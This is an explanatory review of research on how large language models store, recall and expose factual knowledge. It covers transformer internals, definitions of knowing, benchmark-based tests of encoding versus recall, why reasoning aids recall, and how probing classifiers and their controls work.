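# Reading out, changing and acting on knowledge stored in large language models

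## What a language model stores and what counts as knowing

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Its developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text well. A trained model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without consulting a search engine or document, so the weights must hold some information about France, even though training doesn't write facts into a database. Researchers want to find out what a given model has stored, and sometimes to correct it. Both are harder than they look, because what a model stores, what it states and what it does can differ.

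### One sentence on its way through a model

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies two models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". "The capital of France is" has five tokens, and the model starts with a stored vector, or list of numbers, for each.

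These five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "is" can take in something from "France". The feed-forward part (many papers call it the MLP) works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to the vector already there:

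new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream, and the picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The numbers that a model computes along the way are its activations. The model computes them afresh for each text, whereas its weights stay fixed after training.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector x at the final position, here "is", by a matrix E that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: p = softmax(E·x). "Paris" should have a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

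Since every layer adds to the same stream, a researcher can apply this last step early and see what the model would have predicted at that point. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, did this with a mid-sized version of GPT-2. Their prompt gave France and Paris as a worked example and then asked for the capital of Poland. For the first several layers, the prediction was unrelated to Poland or Warsaw. At layer 18 it was "Poland". Then the feed-forward part of layer 19 added a single vector to the stream, and the prediction switched to "Warsaw" and stayed there.

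Merullo and colleagues then copied that vector into a nonsense text about tables and mugs, at a point where the stream represented "China", and "Beijing" became the top-ranked word. The vector seems to work as a general "capital of" operation. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) had already reported similar regularities in simpler word vectors, where Paris minus France plus Italy gives Rome. But across all the countries that Merullo and colleagues tried, the copied vector ranked the right capital first only 21.3% of the time, and they found the mechanism only for relations in which each item has exactly one answer.

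### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The vector that turned Poland into Warsaw came out of a feed-forward layer. These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, and a widely used account of what they do with them comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out a constant term, a feed-forward layer computes

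FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

Here x is the incoming vector, the keys k and values v are rows of two weight matrices, and f is a simple function that, in the standard case, turns negative numbers into zero. The product x·k is large when x fits the pattern that key responds to, and this number sets how much of the matching value v the layer adds to the residual stream. In the example, the vector at "France" would match certain keys, and their values would add information related to Paris, Europe or the French language.

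To test the idea, Geva, Schuster and their co-authors sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most and had graduate students look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In general, keys in the lower layers responded to wording and those in the upper layers to topics.

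The evidence for the values was weaker. If a value predicts what follows its key's pattern, its top token should match the next word in the passage that activated the key most. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and above them the match rate rose to only 3.5%. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would produce. A typical passage also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it, so a fact such as the capital of France should not be pictured as sitting in a single cell.

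The keys in that experiment matched patterns of text rather than facts. In 2023, Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied facts directly. They gave each model about 1,200 queries that it answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and disabled parts of the network to see what stopped working. In their account, early feed-forward layers add associated attributes to the vector at the last token of the subject ("France"), until close to half of the top 50 tokens decoded from it also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early feed-forward outputs cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. Meanwhile, information about the relation ("capital of") moves to the final position, and attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute from the subject vector.

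That final step complicates the key-value account. In GPT-2, an attention update had the eventual answer as its top token in 68.2% of the queries, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. For roughly 30% of these attention extractions, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention part) linked the subject to the answer. So at least some factual associations are stored outside the feed-forward layers. The finding also seems at odds with the Warsaw case, where a feed-forward layer delivered the answer. The prompts and model sizes differed, and both descriptions may be right for their own cases.

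The layers that matter most for recalling facts also seem to differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models. They scrambled the subject of a sentence with noise, restored one component at a time, and measured how much probability the correct answer regained. In GPT and LLaMA models the early feed-forward layers mattered most, as the older work would predict. In models based on Qwen, an open family from Alibaba, the early attention layers mattered most. But a second test, which cut off those same attention layers, barely changed anything, and the results agreed only after the researchers used a blunter intervention that zeroed five layers at once.

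The key-value account is best treated as a working model. It offers a sensible starting point for changing a fact, but it leaves out much of how models retrieve facts. Specialists are similarly cautious. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of the feed-forward layer, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, call the division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers a "commonly held mechanistic hypothesis" that has exceptions.

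### Stored, readable, used

Whether a fact has affected a model's weights, whether anyone can extract it from them, and whether the model uses it are three separate questions.

A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was learned from. The model recalls an encoded fact if it can give that fact in answer to a question, however the question is worded and whichever part of the fact it asks for. No method can list the facts in a model's weights by inspecting them, so evidence that a fact is stored always comes from some way of reading it out. If the readout fails, the fact may be absent or the method may have missed it.

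Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, report a case in which the answers differ. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. "Volvo" appeared among 1,000 sampled answers, but the full reference answer, "Volvo Buses", did not.

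The paper also used a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether a proposed answer is right from the activations the model computes while processing the question and that answer. The probe was not trained on this question. It ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every BMW variant. So the information appears to be in the model, and someone with access to the activations can read it, but the model's own answers mostly contradict it. A third readout, in which the model judged proposed answers as true or false, scored "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" exactly the same. The word "Volvo" in the question may have helped the probe, so this case illustrates the distinction but doesn't prove that the model stores this fact.

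A probe may detect information that no later layer uses. A model can also copy information from the prompt and use it without ever having stored it. Merullo and colleagues found that removing a range of feed-forward layers did comparatively little harm when the answer was in the prompt, but questions that required memory depended on those layers. A test of what the weights store therefore has to keep the answer out of the prompt.

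### What would count as knowing

Researchers often write that a model "knows" a fact without defining the word. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from epistemology and asked how one would test a language model against each.

The loosest test in common use counts a model as knowing a fact if it answers correctly, for example by completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". This test is quick to run and easy to score, but it counts lucky guesses and memorised phrases as knowledge. The result also depends heavily on wording. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may answer "Berlin" here and then complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". The test also misses anything a model stores but fails to produce.

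One remedy, now used in many studies, is to require the same correct answer under every wording. A stricter version also requires correct answers about related facts. It is odd to say a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. The strictest version, which Fierro and colleagues state exactly, requires that the claim is true, that the model assigns it high confidence and believes everything that follows from it, and that the model believes nothing that implies the opposite.

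They tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By the strict definition, the model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this if a sound step-by-step justification is enough, because it gave one. It also knows it under a pragmatic definition taken from the philosopher J. L. Austin, on which knowledge is belief that probably leads to correct conclusions on relevant matters, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always a safe assumption. The strict standard seems too strict for people as well, because many who know what a platypus is would say that mammals do not lay eggs. It is reasonable to require consistency across wordings,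 but probably not across everything that follows logically.

Experts disagree about which definition of knowledge to adopt. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. The definition that did best overall, favoured by 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists, requires knowledge to arise from intellectual virtue, roughly from aiming at the truth and reaching it for that reason. This definition is among the hardest to test, because someone would have to show why the model arrived at its answer. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%.

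Gekhman and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact to the degree that it scores right answers above plausible wrong ones, rather than judging a single answer. This measure can count knowledge that never appears in the output. For the bus, the model's output probabilities ordered 3 of 8 pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, and the probe ordered all 8, so the result depends on which scores one uses. They also leave related facts out of the measure, so a model could rank "Paris" first as the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France.

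The remaining definition requires a state inside the model that represents the fact and also guides what the model does. The "capital of" vector meets a modest version of this requirement, since adding it to the stream changes the output in the expected way. The Volvo example does not yet meet it, because the probe shows that the activations carry the information, but no one has shown that this information affects the model's answer. There is a separate dispute about what else a representation must do to count as a belief. This definition is the closest to what people usually mean when they rely on someone's knowledge, but it takes the most work to apply because it requires experiments on the model's internals as well as on its answers. It also misses knowledge that affects behaviour through mechanisms researchers have not yet found.

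## Testing knowledge by asking questions

The most direct way to find out what a model has stored is to ask it. This needs no access to weights or activations, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. However, wrong answers are hard to interpret.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

Early tests had models complete sentences. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took facts such as (Dante, born in, Florence) and wrote one sentence template for each relation, with a gap where the answer belonged. Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words, and it counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word first. The strongest model they tested was BERT, which learns by guessing hidden words from the text on both sides.

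The larger version of BERT got 32.3% of about 34,000 facts right. It scored 74.5% on relations where each item has exactly one partner, such as countries and capitals, but 24.3% where many answers are possible. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%, so some of BERT's correct answers may have been guesses.

The score could also be too low, since each relation had only one template. Petroni and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, showed how much the wording matters. BERT's top answer to who developed DirectX, a Microsoft product, was "Intel", but its top answer for the gap before "released the DirectX" was "Microsoft". The researchers collected more wordings from Wikipedia sentences and by translating templates into German and back. Without any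 change to the model's weights, the best single wording for each relation raised the smaller BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many wordings raised it to 39.6%.

Some of that gain may come from better guessing. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) points out that optimised prompts can fit a test's distribution of answers instead of bringing out more facts. The fill-in-the-gap format also required single-token answers, which ruled out most names like Mennea's. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) argues that this format can underestimate recall in models trained to predict the next word. Nearly all current models are trained this way, and researchers now usually test them with ordinary questions.

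### Asking a model to judge its own answer

A model can also assess an answer it has already given. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sample an answer to a question, then show the model the question and the proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They take the probability of "(A)" as the probability the model gives to its own answer being correct, and call it P(True). This method doesn't require the model's activations, but it does require its output probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release.

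P(True) is useful if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.7 are correct. Without worked examples in the prompt, calibration was poor and P(True) mostly stayed close to 0.5. Calibration was reasonably good with 20 examples. For the largest model, with 52 billion weights, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than its answers in general.

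Showing the model several of its own attempts at a question also helped it judge whether an answer was right. For a question about the third president of the United States, for example, the prompt lists five sampled answers, including James Monroe once and Thomas Jefferson twice, and then asks whether "James Monroe" is right. This improved the judgements on all the short-answer tasks, but less on long answers such as computer programs.

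The wording of the options also mattered here. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The models date from 2022, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

P(True) measures a model's confidence that an answer is true, which is only indirect evidence that the model has stored the fact. A model may be confident in a common misconception, or it may have stored the right answer but be unable to tell it from a wrong one, as perhaps happened with the Volvo B58.

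### Separating encoding from recall

Neither of these methods can tell whether a failed question concerns a missing fact or an inaccessible one. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, try to separate the two by testing each fact in several ways. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose facts that have a single, stable answer, from a text the model probably saw in training.
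2. For each fact, write tasks that recreate the original context, along with plain questions in several wordings and in both directions.
3. Sample several answers to every question.
4. Grade each answer against a reference answer.
5. Set a threshold for passing a question, and a rule for combining the questions into a verdict on the fact.

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test encoding. The first gives the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asks it to continue. The second gives nearly the same passage but ends with a direct question about the bassist. Chat models need this second version because they may continue a text plausibly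 without stating the fact.

Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in words close to Wikipedia's and one in more conversational language. The other two ask for the band that Paterson helped to form. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Reverse questions are hard to write because many of them have several right answers. A film has only one premiere, but a festival may host dozens, so the benchmark adds the director's name to a question about the 18th Rome Film Festival. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the questions and checked them against web searches. The benchmark leaves out any fact that has an ambiguous question.

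Each model answers every question eight times. A question's grade is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and the model passes if g(q) is above 0.5. Answers that are too vague to grade don't count. If a model names Paterson five times, names someone else twice and once says only "a Scottish musician", its grade is 5/7, or about 0.71, and it passes.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with the original passage, and as known if it passes all four plain questions. The criteria differ because one successful reproduction is enough to show that something is stored, while someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is asked.

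Calderon and colleagues asked the recall questions twice, with and without reasoning, which is text that a model writes before it answers. Some models are specifically trained to reason, while others do so only when prompted. The encoding tasks always ran without reasoning, so that a model couldn't work out an answer it hadn't stored.

Combining these results gives five profiles. In an encoding failure, the fact is neither encoded nor known. In a recall failure, the fact is encoded, but the model can't answer all four questions even with reasoning. In direct recall, the fact is encoded and is known without reasoning. In recall with reasoning, the fact is encoded but is known only when the model reasons. In inference without encoding, the model fails the encoding tasks but can answer the questions once it reasons, perhaps by deduction or a good guess.

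### A batch of 100 facts

Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 13 models. Per 100 facts, it passes at least one encoding task for 98, and it passes all four plain questions without reasoning for 72. An ordinary test would record the other 26 encoded facts as missing, but the model recovers 15 of them with reasoning switched on. The remaining 11 are recall failures, and only two facts are missing altogether.

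The table shows how many facts out of 100 have each profile, for this model and three others. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
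| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models, here mainly Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encode 95 to 98% of the facts but cannot recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that are encoded but not directly known. The smallest Gemma model has stored very little, while the largest has stored most of the facts but cannot recall almost a third of them.

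Rare facts follow a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. But it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Lack of capacity, which earlier work tended to give as the reason for errors about obscure subjects, now looks like a smaller part of the problem for strong models.

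The size of the gap between encoding and recall depends partly on the scoring rule, because passing one task out of two is easier than passing four out of four. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions run in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, but only about 65% when all four answers are required. Even the higher figure leaves 17% of encoded facts unrecalled, so the rule doesn't account for the whole gap. The main results also held at thresholds other than 0.5, up to 0.99.

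In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between questions phrased like Wikipedia and conversational ones, which seems to contradict the older work on wording. This may be because modern models cope better with paraphrase than BERT did. But the tests compared overall rates, and a model could have the same rate for both wordings while failing on different facts. Anyone testing a particular fact should therefore still use more than one wording.

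Cost is another limit, at about $500 for a full profile of one frontier model. A Gemini model also wrote the questions and graded the answers, which might favour Gemini models. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with 98.2% of the grades, but that check doesn't cover the choice of questions. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, because developers probably give it a prominent place in training. The figure of 95 to 98% therefore doesn't measure the share of all facts that these models have stored.

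### Memorised text or a stored fact?

One objection is that a model might complete the passage about Love and Money because it has memorised the string of words, as a person can recite a verse in a language they don't speak. On this view, the encoding test shows that the model has stored the text, but not that it has stored the fact.

Calderon and colleagues define encoding to include such a case, so the question is whether the model can use the information for anything besides recitation. The second encoding task helps a little, because the model has to answer a question instead of continuing the text. But the prompt still includes the original passage, which may be enough to trigger the memorised continuation.

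The results with reasoning are more informative. If the model could only recite, reasoning should not help it answer a plain question about the bassist, especially one that asks for the band. Yet reasoning recovers 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that weren't directly known, compared with at most 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. So passing the encoding test predicts whether the model can eventually use the fact elsewhere. The comparison is confounded, though, because encoded facts are probably also better covered in the training data and easier to work out from related knowledge.

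A model may also be able to guess the answer from the passage. The benchmark's filters were meant to remove guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma model, given the same passages, succeeded on only 14% of the facts. So most answers can't be obvious from the context, although a stronger model could guess more of them.

The objection looks weak for the 15 facts in the batch that Gemini 3 Pro recovers by reasoning, because the model produces them without the passage, in two wordings and both directions. It still stands for the 11 that the model never recovers, because these tests can't show whether those are facts that are hard to recall or text that the model can only repeat. A useful further test would be to rewrite the passage completely while keeping its content, and check whether the model still supplies the missing name.

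### Questions asked backwards

The benchmark asks questions in both directions because of the reversal curse, named in a 2024 paper by Berglund and colleagues. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't name A when given B. For instance, it may answer correctly when asked where the band Oasis played its first concert, but fail when asked which famous band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. One natural interpretation is that training stores the association in only one direction.

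The WikiProfile results confirm that reverse questions are harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, however, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Models can therefore recognise reverse answers that they fail to produce, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, not a missing association.

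This rules out the simplest explanation, that a model that can't answer the reverse question lacks the information. But it doesn't show that the association is stored in both directions. A multiple-choice question about Paterson's band lists "Love and Money" among the options, and the model may start from that name and retrieve its bassist in the usual direction. Doing this for every option would give the right answer even if the model had stored the association only from band to bassist. The safer interpretation is that the fact is stored, but the reverse question doesn't provide the cue needed to retrieve it.

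These readings differ little in practice. Under either one, a wrong answer to a reverse question is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, and reasoning may help because the model can propose candidate answers and check them. With reasoning, GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions shrinks from 9 percentage points to 2.

### Why reasoning helps recall

Why reasoning should help a model remember where a band first played is less obvious than why it helps with mathematics, because the question has no intermediate steps. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made the answers of models trained to reason more consistently correct, so the benefit for these models can't come mainly from more varied answers raising the chance that one is right. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because a prompt told them to, were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to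 be right every time.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so that the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. They tested them on two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified, which has realistic and difficult questions, and EntityQuestions, which asks for things like the author of a book. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for all three models, and nearly doubled it for one model on SimpleQA-Verified. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that breaking a problem into steps isn't the main cause.

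Their first experiment tested whether the extra computation is enough. A model runs through all its layers for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain can't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never matched real reasoning across the full range of samples.

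The second experiment tested the content of the reasoning. The researchers extracted the facts that the model mentioned while reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then asked the question again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in the prompt. This recovered most of the improvement measured over many samples, and it worked clearly better than meaningless text of the same length. The related facts seem to prime the model's recall, as thinking about a school can bring back a teacher's name.

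One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. With reasoning off, it still answered correctly when the prompt listed the first nine kings, but it named the seventh king when the prompt contained filler of the same length instead. This example of priming isn't ideal because the list also removes the need to count. The averages across both question sets are better evidence.

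Because the model generates these primes itself, some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each piece of reasoning with a version of Gemini that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checked fact was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could explain part of this difference, because models are more likely both to invent facts and to answer wrongly when a question is hard. Comparing reasoning with and without errors for the same question reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. A line fitted to the success rates had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. Random error in the measured rates can also pull such a slope below 1, so invented facts plausibly do harm, but how much is uncertain. Like the tests of filler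 and priming, this analysis covers only one model.

When Gekhman and colleagues kept only reasoning that contained facts and in which every fact was verified, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filter has limited use for answering questions, because anyone who can search the web for every intermediate fact could look up the answer instead. They suggest using the same check in training, to reward models for recalling true facts on the way to an answer.

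## Training a probe to read knowledge from activations

The Volvo B58 example suggested that a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model's answers leave out. Belinkov (2021) calls the basic idea simple in *Probing Classifiers*, but also reviews a range of methodological problems. Early probes mostly predicted linguistic properties such as parts of speech. To study knowledge, researchers train probes to predict whether an answer is correct. The method requires access to the activations, so outsiders can use it only on open models.

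### The procedure

The first step is to collect labelled examples. *LUMOS* (2026) follows the common practice of pairing each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. The incorrect answer comes from the model's own output where possible. Invented wrong answers are easier to get, but a model often gives them a low probability, as Gekhman and colleagues point out in *Inside-Out*. The probe could then learn to tell probable answers from improbable ones instead of true answers from false ones.

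If a probe is trained on whatever answers the model generates, labelled as correct or wrong, most of the correct ones come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so the probe may learn only to recognise familiar questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained on questions that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most probable token. They used that answer as the correct example. For the incorrect example, they sampled 200 more answers to the same question at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random, and picked a wrong one.

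Next, the researcher runs each question and answer through the model and saves the residual stream at one layer and one token. The choice of token makes a large difference. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", and found that probes usually worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, here "Hartford". They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions, a probe on a 7-billion-weight Mistral model reached 0.85 at the exact answer but only 0.71 at the last generated token.

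Probes usually work best on middle and later layers. The best layer varies, so researchers train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on separate development questions. Using the test questions to choose the layer would inflate the result, because the highest of several dozen noisy scores is partly due to luck.

The probe itself is usually a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

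Here h is the saved vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. If w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and if it is 2, p is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model's own weights, to give correct answers a high p and incorrect ones a low p. It usually includes a penalty that keeps w small.

All examples about an entity should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. A random split could put a question about France's capital in the training set and the same question in other words in the test set. The probe may then have learned from the training labels that France goes with Paris. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set. Since each marriage gives two facts, they also made sure that, in questions about marriages, no person asked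 about in one set was an answer in the other.

Templates also need to be held out of training, because a probe can learn the quirks of a sentence pattern. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Their examples used 30 logical structures. They held out each structure in turn, training a probe on the other 29 and testing it on the one held out.

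The last step is to test the probe on different data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but a simple score based on the model's output probabilities usually did about as well. Probes beat that score mainly when the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts.

Probes can classify the same statements less accurately when their form changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos, negated sentences, changed the word order and translated statements into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes on an 8-billion-weight Llama model reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as the text became less predictable to the model, and this held across ten models with up to 70 billion weights. The researchers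 retrained the probes on the altered text, so the drop can't come only from probes that fit the original wording. They conclude that the models' representations are themselves brittle, although heavy typos may also make it hard to tell which entity a statement is about.

### How a probe can learn the task itself

Logistic regression can only weight and add up the numbers in the activation vector. A small neural network can combine them in more complicated ways, and it often scores as well or better. But a flexible probe can compute something that the model hasn't computed.

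A probe can predict parts of speech well even if the model has computed nothing about grammar. Suppose the activations at each word encoded only which word it is. With enough labelled examples, a probe could still learn that "dog" is usually a noun and "eat" usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

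To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the same probes to predict the random tags. Because these tags have nothing to do with language, a probe can only get them right by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They call the difference between a probe's scores on the real and random tags selectivity. They used ELMo, a language model that predates current chatbots.

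| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the network could have reached much of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word.

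Larger probes also need more training data, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes. Another argument for linear probes is that they find information in a form the model could readily use. A feed-forward layer responds to the residual stream through products of the form x·k, and a linear probe computes the same kind of product. But a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so its failure doesn't show that the information is absent, and it's worth checking a negative result with a small neural network.

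### Controls for a knowledge probe

Hewitt and Liang's control needs adapting for facts. If the training and test sets share no entities, a probe can't predict random labels attached to those entities, so it will pass the control automatically. But answers often recur. "BMW" may be the right answer to many questions about manufacturers, and a probe could learn to favour it whatever the question. Giving each answer a random label would show how easily the probe memorises answers.

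However, selectivity is a rough warning rather than an exact measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random labels is a fairly trivial task, best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes did much worse on random labels when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity.

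A second control is a classifier that sees only the text. If it performs as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has computed anything about correctness. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points.

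A probe can also predict correctness less well than simple features of the visible answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a probe on a 4-billion-weight model predicted which were correct with an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84, depending on how strict the grading was. Predictions from ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete, reached 0.95 to 0.97. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so a reader could often see the error without knowing the subject.

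A probe can also do well by detecting another property that varies with the label. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a text. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. To check for this, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled among examples at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between labels and activations. The probes trained on real labels beat these by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position can't explain the whole result.

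With factual questions, the researcher could shuffle labels within groups that share a relation, an answer length or a level of popularity. The researcher could also check whether the probe is only reading the model's preference, because a model that is usually right will usually prefer the true answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the right option was consistently more accurate than the model's answers, so it must have learned something besides the model's choice.

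### Activations that predict errors

Orgad and colleagues tested whether activations reveal that a model has made a mistake. They graded answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and trained linear probes on the results. On trivia questions, the probe for the Mistral chat model scored 0.85, while P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being correct, scored 0.74 when applied to the exact answer. For the Llama chat model, the probe scored 0.83, P(True) scored 0.73, and the output probabilities alone scored 0.79.

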